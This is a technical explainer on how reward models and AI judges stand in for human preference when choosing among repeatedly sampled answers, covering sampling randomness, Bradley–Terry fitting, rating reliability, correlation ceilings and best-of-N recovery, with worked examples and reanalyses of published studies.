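# Reward models and AI judges as stand-ins for human preference in repeated sampling, and how consistency and diversity are measured

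## What is sampled, what is scored and what the scores stand for

A language model can write many different answers to the same prompt. Researchers sample repeatedly to find out how a model behaves, and developers do it to pick out one good answer. Both need the answers rated, and people are too slow and expensive to rate them all, so a program usually does the scoring. It may be a reward model, which gives each answer a single number for quality, or a judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. The score stands in for a person's opinion, and it may match that opinion well or badly.

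In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 25 models 50 times on each of 100 open-ended prompts (prompts with no single right answer). This produced 125,000 answers, but they collected human ratings for only 750. With 25 people rating each one, even that took 18,750 ratings.

One of their prompts was "Write a metaphor about time". Most of the answers from the 25 models fell into two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. The example below uses the same prompt, but its six answers and their ratings and scores are invented.

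| Answer | Meaning | Mean human rating (1 to 5) | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | river | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| A2 | river | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| A3 | river | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| A4 | weaver | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| A5 | thief | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| A6 | muddled | 2.1 | −0.8 |

The six answers form a candidate pool, meaning all the answers sampled for one prompt. People like the thief answer best, while the reward model scores a river answer highest. A6 ranks last by both measures.

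### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the next token. After "Time is a", the draw might land on "river" or on "thief", and the rest of the answer has to follow from there. A small random difference early on can therefore end in a different metaphor, and not just a different adjective.

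Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example of four candidate tokens with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of $T = 1$, the top token has a probability of 0.637 and the bottom one 0.019. Halving the temperature raises the top token's probability to 0.869 and lowers the bottom one's to about 0.001. Doubling it instead lowers the top token's probability to 0.453 and raises the bottom one's to 0.079. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token is chosen every time, which is called greedy decoding. Many studies also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Jiang and colleagues sampled at $T = 1$ and $p = 0.9$.

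Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the outputs of commercial model services vary even at temperature 0. Researchers also can't always choose the temperature. According to Moonshot AI's documentation for its model Kimi K2.6, users cannot change the temperature and each request returns only one answer, so anyone who wants fifty answers has to send the prompt fifty times.

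Variance is the usual measure of how much the randomness matters. It is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, so identical numbers have a variance of zero and a single outlier can raise it a lot. If a factor explains 30% of the variance, then 30% of this spread comes from differences in that factor.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle, wording the request in ten ways and drawing 100 answers for each combination of model and wording. The wording explained 4.22% of the variance in how many ideas an answer contained, while repeated draws from the same model with the same wording accounted for 33.70%. With one answer per wording, differences in the number of ideas would therefore mostly reflect chance. Single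 draws are more informative about originality, which an automatic scorer rated, because wording explained 36.43% of the variance and repeated draws 10.56%.

Averages over many prompts vary less between runs than results from a single prompt. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that every benchmark was run three times and that almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs. The benchmark that varied most had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation was about three points. A study of one prompt can't average over prompts, so it needs many answers.

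### How a reward model gets its scores

People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, nearly always by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is then

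$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. In the example, A1 scores 1.0 higher than A5, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73, so the scores predict that about 73 people in 100 would choose the river over the thief. The ratings, however, favor A5. A1 scores 2.7 higher than the muddled A6, which gives a predicted share of 94%, and that prediction looks much safer.

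Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how reward models are usually built. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. Each comparison pushes on the two scores with strength $1 - \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the current score of the answer the person chose minus that of the other answer. If the model scores the chosen answer 2.7 higher, the push is 0.06. If it scores the chosen answer 1.0 lower, the push is 0.73. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong or can barely separate.

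Only differences between scores enter the formula. Add 10 to all six scores in the table and every predicted choice stays the same, so the minus sign on A6 has no meaning by itself. And since each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, one could add a different constant for every prompt without changing the fit. Nothing in the comparisons directly settles whether a 1.9 on this prompt is better than a 1.5 on some other one. (A trained network may still give scores that are roughly comparable across prompts, because it has to reuse the same weights everywhere, but that is a hope and needs checking.)

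The formula also uses a single $r$ for all annotators. Liu and colleagues note that this assumes annotators share the same preferences, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. A common fix multiplies the score difference by a reliability weight for each annotator. This accounts for careless annotators, but not for careful ones who prefer different kinds of metaphor.

### How a judge gives a verdict

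A judge needs only a prompt, with no training on comparisons. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gave two small models the instruction, the answer and a rubric, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. The rubric covered criteria such as correctness, relevance and clarity, and described what each band of twenty points should mean. A pairwise judge compares two answers and names the better one. The pairwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) allowed the verdicts A, B and TIE.

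Pointwise judging takes only one call per answer, but it tends to be coarse. Landesberg's pointwise judge, GPT-5, used only about 20 distinct values on a scale of 0 to 100, so two answers of similar quality got the same score about two times in three. Pairwise judging, in which the judge compares two answers, agrees better with people, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). But it takes more calls. The verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so careful researchers ask twice with the order swapped. Verdicts can also run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so the usual shortcuts for sorting a list don't work and the judge has to compare every pair. The six metaphors would take 30 calls (15 pairs, each judged twice), compared with 6 for pointwise scoring, and fifty answers would take 2,450, compared with 50.

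It isn't clear whether pairwise or pointwise judging is harder to fool. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studied answers with distracting features that judges favor but that don't improve quality. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, and pointwise scores in only 9%. Yet *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites earlier work in which adversarial answers fooled pointwise scoring more easily. It is probably safest to test the chosen format on the kind of answers it will score.

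### Keeping the top answer, and what its score is worth

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N: sample $N$ answers to a prompt, score each, and keep the one with the highest score,

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1, \dots, N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

with a random pick if several tie for first place. It requires no further training and works with almost any model. Applied to the table, best-of-6 returns A1. The user gets a river with a rating of 3.8 and never sees the thief, which people put at 4.1.

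A1's 3.8 summarises what people said about this answer, while its 1.9 is a proxy score, predicted by a model trained on other people's comparisons of other answers. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, make a similar distinction between learned scores and programmatic checks, such as running a piece of code against its tests. Such a check can be incomplete, but whether the code passes is a matter of fact. The reliability of a learned score depends on the model's training data and on how the score is used. Average accuracy is not enough for best-of-N, which uses only the highest score in each pool. As $N$ grows, it can increasingly pick answers that the model overrates, a problem called overoptimization.

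"Reference label" is a neutral term for whatever a study treats as the truth about quality when it checks a proxy. Studies use different reference labels. Landesberg uses "oracle" for the scores that came with the data in the main benchmark, for objective correctness on a set of mathematics problems, and, in some smaller tests, for the verdicts of another language model, GPT-5.2. These labels are not interchangeable, because close agreement with a stronger model is weak evidence about human preference until somebody has compared that model with people too.

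### Three things called consistency

"Consistency" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a study can find plenty of one and very little of another.

Consistency can mean agreement among human raters. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of answers, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.428 overall. It was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, so agreement on a prompt about metaphors would probably be closer to the lower figure. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for a model that learns from these labels. That bound seems too low if the model is predicting the majority vote, because the majority vote of three experts varies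 less than one expert's judgment, and a model could match it more often than the experts match each other.

Some of the disagreement comes from people contradicting their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same option in 68.0% of 75 cases. Where the original preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases, not far from the half expected by chance.

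Consistency can also mean judge repeatability, which is how often a judge gives the same verdict when asked again about the same answers. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on pairs of chatbot conversations. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Tiwari's two judges were far more repeatable, giving exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers, but this repeatability did not indicate quality.

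Explaining why requires one more statistic, correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relation. A rank correlation uses the order of the items instead of their values.

Tiwari's judges correlated with the average human rating at 0.275 and 0.340. Noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain these low figures, because the nine raters correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. That agreement is unusually high, but the answers came from GPT-2, a very small and old model, so good and bad ones may have been easy to tell apart. A judge's repeatability doesn't show that it agrees with people, since a judge that gave every answer a 70 would also be perfectly repeatable.

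Consistency can also be a property of the answers. Hariri and colleagues distinguish finding at least one correct answer from producing correct answers every time. For example, a model that has an independent 80% chance of being right on each attempt has a 99.97% chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts, but a 33% chance of getting all five right. When a task has no correct answer, as with the metaphors, answer consistency has to mean similar content or similar quality. A1 to A5 are close in quality, scoring between 3.6 and 4.1, but they offer three different ideas.

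Papers use "self-consistency" in different senses. Tiwari uses it to describe a judge that repeats its own scores. Hariri and colleagues follow an older usage, in which it means sampling many answers and choosing the most common one.

### The order of work

The first step is to compare the scores with human ratings, since selecting by a score that doesn't track them is wasted effort. The second is to repeat the judgement, which shows how much of any mismatch is noise in the judge. The third is to measure how consistent the answers are and how many distinct meanings they contain, before selection discards most of them. It makes sense to choose $N$ and keep the top answer only after these steps. A small sample of fresh human ratings can then help correct any remaining error in the scores before anyone reports a result.

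## Collecting human ratings and comparing the scores with them

Checking a proxy score requires human ratings, and how researchers collect them limits what the comparison can show. For example, with only three raters per answer, even a perfect reward model may look mediocre.

### Choosing what to ask and how many people to ask

Raters can give each answer a number, or they can compare two answers at a time. Numbers take less work to collect, as they do with AI judges, and they can show that every answer is bad, which a comparison can't. But people use scales differently. If a generous person rates one answer and a strict person rates another, the gap between their ratings means little. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person sees both answers. It doesn't show how much better one answer is, so some studies offer graded options such as "slightly better" and "much better".

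An answer needs more raters when people's ratings of it vary more. If ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of one point, an average of 3 ratings has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 0.58 points, and an average of 25 has one of 0.2. In the example, the thief beats A1 by 0.3 points. With 25 separate raters for each answer, the standard error of that difference would be 0.28, so the lead could easily be due to chance. It would take about 90 raters per answer to make the lead twice its standard error.

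Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, so a study also needs human ratings of several answers per prompt. Ratings of one answer to each of 750 prompts would show whether scores and ratings rise together across prompts, but not whether the highest-scoring answer to a given prompt is the one people prefer.

Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose ten people rated each metaphor. A1 got eight 4s and two 3s, and A5 got six 5s, one 4, one 3 and two 2s. Those ratings give the averages in the table, 3.8 and 4.1, but nobody minds the river and a few people dislike the thief. Shannon entropy is a common way to record this. If a share $p_k$ of the raters gave the rating $k$, the entropy is

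$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when everybody gives the same rating, and 2.32 bits when all five ratings are equally common. A1 has an entropy of 0.72 bits and A5 has 1.57. But entropy ignores how far apart the ratings are. An answer that gets half 4s and half 5s has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one that gets half 1s and half 5s. Their variances are 0.25 and 4, so the variance is worth reporting too.

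### The Infinity-Chat ratings

Infinity-Chat, a dataset that Jiang and colleagues built from real user prompts, has the densest ratings of open-ended answers. Its 18,750 ratings cover 15 answers to each of 50 prompts. Each answer has 25 raters, while earlier preference datasets typically had about three. The researchers also collected 12,500 pairwise labels for the same prompts, 25 for each of ten pairs per prompt. Raters chose from five options, ranging from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better".

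The raters were 2,296 people from the recruitment site Prolific. All spoke English as their first language, and most were from the United States, Britain and Canada. They rated how well each answer achieved the user's goal, on a scale of 1 to 5, and were told to follow their intuition when unsure.

To choose the answers, the researchers pooled many models' responses to a prompt, sorted them into 15 clusters and drew one answer from each. Because models often repeat themselves, a random draw might have given people many similar answers to rate. But the 15 answers chosen this way differ more than a typical candidate pool from one model would, so the results don't carry over directly to best-of-N.

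Jiang and colleagues compared the average human rating of each answer with scores from 56 language models, 6 reward models and 4 judges, all based on models that are now old. The language models' score was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with the sign reversed so that more predictable text scores higher. The four judges were two models, GPT-4o and the small specialised judge Prometheus, each used with two rubrics, one for overall quality and the other for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

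The average correlation with the human ratings was 0.361 for the language models, 0.330 for the reward models and 0.305 for the judges. The language models' scores, which measure only familiarity, thus correlated with the ratings about as well as the scores from the models built to predict preference.

The researchers then looked at answers of similar quality. For the ratings, they removed answers whose average was unusually high or low, which at the strictest setting left 598 of 750. For the pairs, they kept the 300 of 500 that the most raters had called similar. Nearly every correlation fell:

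| Scorer | All 750 ratings | 598 most alike | All 500 pairs | 300 most alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| QRM-Gemma 27B reward model | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B reward model | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o, overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
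| GPT-4o, helpful/harmless/honest | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

It isn't clear which correlation these are, because they are labelled Spearman (a rank correlation) in the captions but Pearson (the ordinary kind) in the running text and the methods appendix. The two can differ a great deal. For the six metaphors, the Pearson correlation between ratings and reward scores is 0.84 and the Spearman correlation is 0.03. Almost all of the Pearson figure comes from the muddled A6, whose rating and reward score are both far below the rest. Perplexity can also have extreme values, so the language models' lead might depend on which correlation was used. The team released its code and data, so recomputing a few rows of the tables should show which one it was.

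### How much of the fall comes from a narrow range

The correlations would have fallen on similar answers whatever the models' training data. Removing A6 from the example changes the Pearson correlation from 0.84 to −0.80, although the reward model is the same. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models do worse on similar answers because their training data mostly contains answers that differ clearly, and that may also be true.

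There are two separate effects here, and the first is noise in the ratings. Treat the average rating of an answer as its true quality, meaning what an unlimited number of raters would say on average, plus chance error. Let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance of true quality across answers, $\sigma_E^2$ the variance between raters of the same answer, and $n$ the number of raters. The reliability of the average rating is the share of its variance that reflects true quality:

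$$R = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/n}$$

A perfect proxy would equal true quality. Its covariance with the average rating is $\sigma_T^2$, because chance error is unrelated to quality. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/n}} = \sqrt{R}$$

The highest correlation any proxy can have with the mean human rating is the square root of that rating's reliability. For example, a rater variance of 1.0 and a true variance of 0.25 are plausible for a five-point scale, though the researchers don't report these values. They give a maximum correlation of 0.93 with 25 raters and 0.65 with 3. If the answers are more alike and the true variance is only 0.04, the maximum with 25 raters drops to 0.71.

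On these assumptions, noise can't explain why the reward models reach only 0.33 on the full set. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.93 to correct for the noise raises this only to 0.36.

The second effect involves the proxy's own errors. They stay as large as before when the answers become more alike, so they drown out a smaller signal. For a proxy with a correlation of $r$ on the full set, keeping only answers with similar ratings should give

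$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the ratings that remain, divided by the original one. This standard formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter throughout. It already includes the noise in the ratings, because it starts from the observed correlation.

Jiang and colleagues also report correlations for the 80%, 60% and 40% of answers with the closest ratings in the whole collection. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the middle 40% have 30% of the original standard deviation. Putting $u = 0.30$ and $r = 0.33$ into the formula gives a correlation of 0.10. The next table compares the reported correlations with the ones that a narrower range of ratings alone would produce.

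| Answers kept | Reward models: reported | Expected | Judges: reported | Expected | Language models: reported | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The match is close, so narrowing could explain nearly all of the fall, and there is little sign that the reward models and judges are especially weak on similar answers. They fall slightly further than expected at 80%, perhaps because a few terrible answers like A6 made up much of the original spread. But a gap of 0.05 is not much larger than the chance error for 600 answers.

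Another result points the same way. When the researchers picked the closest 40% of answers separately for each prompt, the reward models' correlation barely moved, from 0.330 to 0.300. That selection leaves the differences between prompts in place, so the overall range stays wider. (It also suggests that much of the 0.330 may come from differences between prompts, which are no help in choosing among answers to one prompt.)

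The low correlations still matter, because a score that correlates with ratings at 0.10 gives little guidance to someone choosing among several good answers. But their cause is uncertain, so the remedy is too, since training on closer pairs may not help much if the models are equally imprecise everywhere.

The published ratings could settle this. To estimate their reliability, one would randomly split the 25 raters of each answer into two groups and correlate the groups' average ratings, both for the full set and for each subset. One would then make an artificial proxy by adding random noise to the human averages until its correlation with them is 0.33, and apply the same selection to it. If the correlation falls clearly more for the real reward models than for the artificial proxy, the reward models have a particular problem with similar answers.

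The ceiling also affects how to spend a rating budget. With the variances assumed above, 18,750 ratings could cover 6,250 answers with 3 raters each instead of 750 answers with 25 each. The raw correlation would be lower, but the standard error of the noise-corrected correlation would be about 0.02 instead of 0.04, provided the extra answers came from new prompts. Many raters per answer are worth the money when the study is about individual answers or disagreement among raters.

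### Answers that people disagree about

Jiang and colleagues found that correlation also fell on answers that divided the raters. They ranked the answers by the entropy of their ratings. The reward models' average correlation with the human ratings was 0.29 for the 120 most disputed answers, 0.18 for the top 60 and −0.07 for the top 30.

This finding is less reliable, partly because a correlation based on 30 answers has a standard error of almost 0.2. Selecting by entropy also narrows the range of average ratings again, because the most disputed answers tend to have similar averages. An answer whose ratings spread evenly over all five points, for example, has an average of exactly 3. The result also depends on how disagreement is measured. When the researchers instead used the share of raters who hadn't chosen the most common rating, the reward models' correlation on the top 30 was 0.38,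 higher than on the full set. The reward models' results therefore aren't consistent across methods, although the researchers describe the findings that way.

The pairwise version has a different flaw. Its measure of disagreement is

$$1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + 0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ count the people who prefer each answer and $C_{\text{tie}}$ counts those who call them similar. The highest possible value is 0.5, which an even split between the two answers reaches. But if all 25 raters agree that the answers are similar, the formula also gives 0.5. The "most disputed" pairs thus include pairs on which everyone agreed, and the test partly repeats the one for similar quality.

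### Predicting which answer people choose

Accuracy on pairs is easier to interpret than a correlation, since guessing gets 50%. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The study left out ties and counted how often a reward model gave the winning answer the higher score.

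| Type of prompt | Pairs | Public model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57% | 74% |
| Maths | 120 | 71% | 88% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 66% | 72% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 60% | 74% |

The public model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The proprietary one belongs to LM Arena, which runs the website. It is four times as large, and its developers trained it on more than five million human comparisons. Many of those probably came from the same site, which may give it an advantage in this comparison. The samples are small, with margins of error of roughly 5 to 8 points, and the public model's 57% on coding is barely distinguishable from guessing.

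Accuracy at predicting single votes has a ceiling below 100%, for the same reason that correlations have one. If the larger share $q$ of people prefers one answer, two random people agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and the best possible prediction of a single vote is right with probability $q$. The experts in the earlier study of research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, and at that level even a perfect predictor would get at most about 83% of single votes right. The proprietary model's 74% on everyday requests looks better against that figure than against 100%. Its 88% on maths is above 83%, presumably because people agree more often when one answer is simply wrong.

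The choice of reward model can change a study's conclusions. Li and colleagues ranked 18 language models on everyday requests twice, using a different reward model's scores each time, and the rankings had a correlation of only 0.25.

### Creative writing

Reward models and judges seem to do worst on creative writing, though the published figures vary a lot. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from poems to advertising copy. To leave only literary quality to judge, the researchers first removed texts with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. Three trained annotators then scored each remaining text from 0 to 3. A pair counted only if at least two of them agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

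Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 AI judges averaged 53.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. By contrast, *Beyond Correctness* cites 95% accuracy for reward models on the objective tasks of RewardBench, a standard benchmark where answers can fail because of factual errors or safety violations.

The abstract also reports that generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before deciding, reach 81.8%, but that is one model's score in English. Three such models were tested in two languages, and the other five scores range from 50.3% to 73.3%. All six scores average 65%, which is 12 points above the ordinary reward models, compared with 29 points for the 81.8% score alone.

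Some of the other figures need care too. Two of the ordinary reward models have exactly the same English accuracy in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. One of the four, AceMath, was made for mathematics. The largest swings, such as 18.2% against 81.8% on Chinese poetry, are probably based on 11 or 22 pairs, since nearly all the scores in that column are multiples of one eleventh. The researchers describe the texts as matched for length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts have a standard deviation of 1,802, against 593 for the rejected ones, so length could still have raised or lowered the models' accuracy.

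*LitBench* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the labels 73% of the time, and reward models trained on creative writing did significantly better. But the labels came from Reddit users rather than trained annotators, and on newly generated stories, a reward model trained on those labels disagreed with human judges about 40% of the time. So a reward model can learn something about literary taste from the right data, but much of its advantage may be specific to the readers who supplied the labels.

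### Length and formatting

A reward model is biased toward long or neatly formatted answers if length or formatting raises its scores more than it raises human ratings. High scores for such answers don't show bias on their own, because people often like them too.

RM-Bench, a benchmark built to detect this, pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and varies the style of both. In the easy setting the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal setting the styles match, and in the hard setting the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that five public reward models picked the correct answer in 82% to 91% of easy cases, 68% to 74% of normal ones and 37% to 50% of hard ones, where all five were at or below chance.

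Zhu and colleagues mainly studied a related bias, in favour of particular models. They had reward models score many language models' answers to 805 prompts and compared each model's average score with its rating on Chatbot Arena. The two were strongly correlated. This is consistent with the weak correlations for Infinity-Chat, because averaging over 805 prompts removes most random errors. Systematic errors remain, however. For example, a version of Gemma 2 with extra preference training got higher average scores than some models that people clearly prefer to it.

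To correct this, they use the Arena ratings to calculate how often people should prefer one model's answers to another's. They lower the overrated model's scores by a constant so that the reward model predicts the same win rate. Then they label a new set of pairs with the adjusted scores and train the reward model on them. For the Skywork reward model, accuracy on the chat portion of RM-Bench rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. The researchers also say that the method makes reward models more robust to style, but in the hard setting accuracy rose for two of the five models and fell for the other three.

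When a user asks for a particular style, a reward model should favor answers in that style. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with four answers to each task in different styles, such as terse and formal or chatty and long, and prompts that each ask for one of those styles. The best of 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (the public model from the Arena comparison), scored the answer in the requested style higher in 70% of pairs. A small language model acting as a pointwise judge got only 44%, below chance, probably because pointwise judges give many ties and the test counts a tie as a mistake. Language models generated the answers and prompts, and people inspected only a fifth of the tasks, so the test measures whether scores follow style instructions, not whether they match human taste.

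Anyone with ratings and scores for the same answers can check for a length bias directly. Suppose that scores correlate with ratings at 0.33 and with length at 0.5, while ratings correlate with length at 0.3. The partial correlation, which estimates the agreement among answers of equal length, is

$$\frac{0.33 - 0.5 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.5^2)(1 - 0.3^2)}} = 0.22$$

A third of the apparent agreement would then come from length. Some of that third may be legitimate, if people like longer answers because they contain more. The gap between 0.5 and 0.3 is better evidence of bias, since it shows that the score tracks length more closely than the raters' judgments do. With few raters, though, noise also lowers the 0.3, so a fair comparison requires dividing it by the ceiling first.

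## Testing whether the score picks the best answer to a prompt

A score can agree well with human ratings across a whole dataset and still be bad at choosing among the answers to one prompt. Some prompts get good answers nearly every time and others get poor ones. Telling these prompts apart raises a score's correlation with human ratings over all the answers, but it doesn't help with best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

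### Separating the prompts from the answers

Without the muddled A6, the correlation between the ratings and reward scores of the other five metaphors is −0.80. Suppose the model also gave five answers to a much harder prompt, with the same numbers except that every rating was 2 points lower and every reward score 3 points lower. The correlation within each prompt would be −0.80, so the reward model would tend to give worse answers higher scores on both prompts. Across all ten answers, however, the correlation would be 0.93.

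Landesberg separates the two kinds of agreement by splitting every number into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. If $S_{x,i}$ is the proxy score of answer $i$ to prompt $x$, and $O_{x,i}$ is its reference label, then

$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i}, \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between $\varepsilon^S$ and $\varepsilon^O$, taken over the answers to all the prompts together. If every prompt has the same number of answers, the ordinary correlation is a weighted sum:

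$$r = \sqrt{B_S B_O}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{W_S W_O}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $B_S$ and $B_O$ are the shares of the variance in scores and labels that lie between prompts, $W_S$ and $W_O$ are the remaining shares, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the prompt averages. In the example with two prompts, 95% of the variance in scores and 97% of the variance in ratings lie between the prompts, so the disagreement within them has little effect on the overall correlation.

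### What selection gains

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring answer is also the best one by the reference label. A random pick from four answers gets 25%. This measure is easy to understand, but it treats a near miss like a disaster. Recovery also takes account of how good the chosen answer is. It is the gain from selecting by proxy score, divided by the gain from perfect selection, with a random pick as the baseline for both:

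$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\bar{O}_{\text{proxy}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{O}_{\text{best}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}$$

The six metaphors have an average rating of 3.53. The reward model picks A1, rated 3.80, and the best answer is rated 4.10, so recovery is (3.80 − 3.53)/(4.10 − 3.53), or about 47%. This gain comes entirely from avoiding A6, and the score ranks the good answers almost backwards. Without A6, the average rating is 3.82, so A1 is slightly worse than a random pick and recovery is −7%.

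A judge that gives many tied scores can also correlate well with the ratings yet often miss the best answer. Suppose a judge scores A1 to A5 at 85 each and A6 at 40. Its correlation with the ratings is 0.97, but 10 of the 15 pairs are tied, so the selected answer is a random draw from the five good ones. Recovery averages 51%, slightly better than the reward model's, and top-1 accuracy is 20%. The tie rate, which is the share of same-prompt pairs with equal scores, reveals this problem.

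In an idealised case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose the quality of the answers to a prompt follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is

$$S = \rho\, O + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\; Z$$

where $Z$ is independent noise with the same distribution. The score then also has a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with quality is $\rho$, and an answer with score $s$ has an expected quality of $\rho s$. If the highest of $N$ scores is $m_N$ on average, the chosen answer has an average quality of $\rho\, m_N$. Perfect selection would reach $m_N$, because quality and score have the same distribution, and a random pick gets 0. Recovery is therefore $\rho$, whatever the value of $N$. Ties and lopsided distributions break this rule, but it's a useful first guess.

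### A test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers each. Two answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge, which the study identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
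| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs with tied scores | 67% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Picking answers by the judge's scores gained only a fifth of what perfect selection would have gained, even though many teams would accept its correlation of 0.47. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. By the formula above, agreement about answers to the same prompt contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The judge's scores also understated the differences between answers. When one answer was 10 points better than another by the reference label, the judge scored it only 1.8 points higher on average.

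When the judge gave two answers different scores, the better answer got the higher score 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers this to 55.2%. The reference labels tied in only 16% of pairs, so most of the judge's ties were between answers that the reference labels rated differently.

Landesberg attributes the ties to the judge using only about 20 distinct values. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the study's own simulation recovery falls only from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 levels. The judge probably gives most decent answers to a prompt the same few values, so the other levels don't help separate them. Landesberg also found that rounding the scores to 20 levels changed nothing, but the scores had only about 20 distinct values to begin with. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because a rescaling that keeps their order leaves the same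 answer on top.

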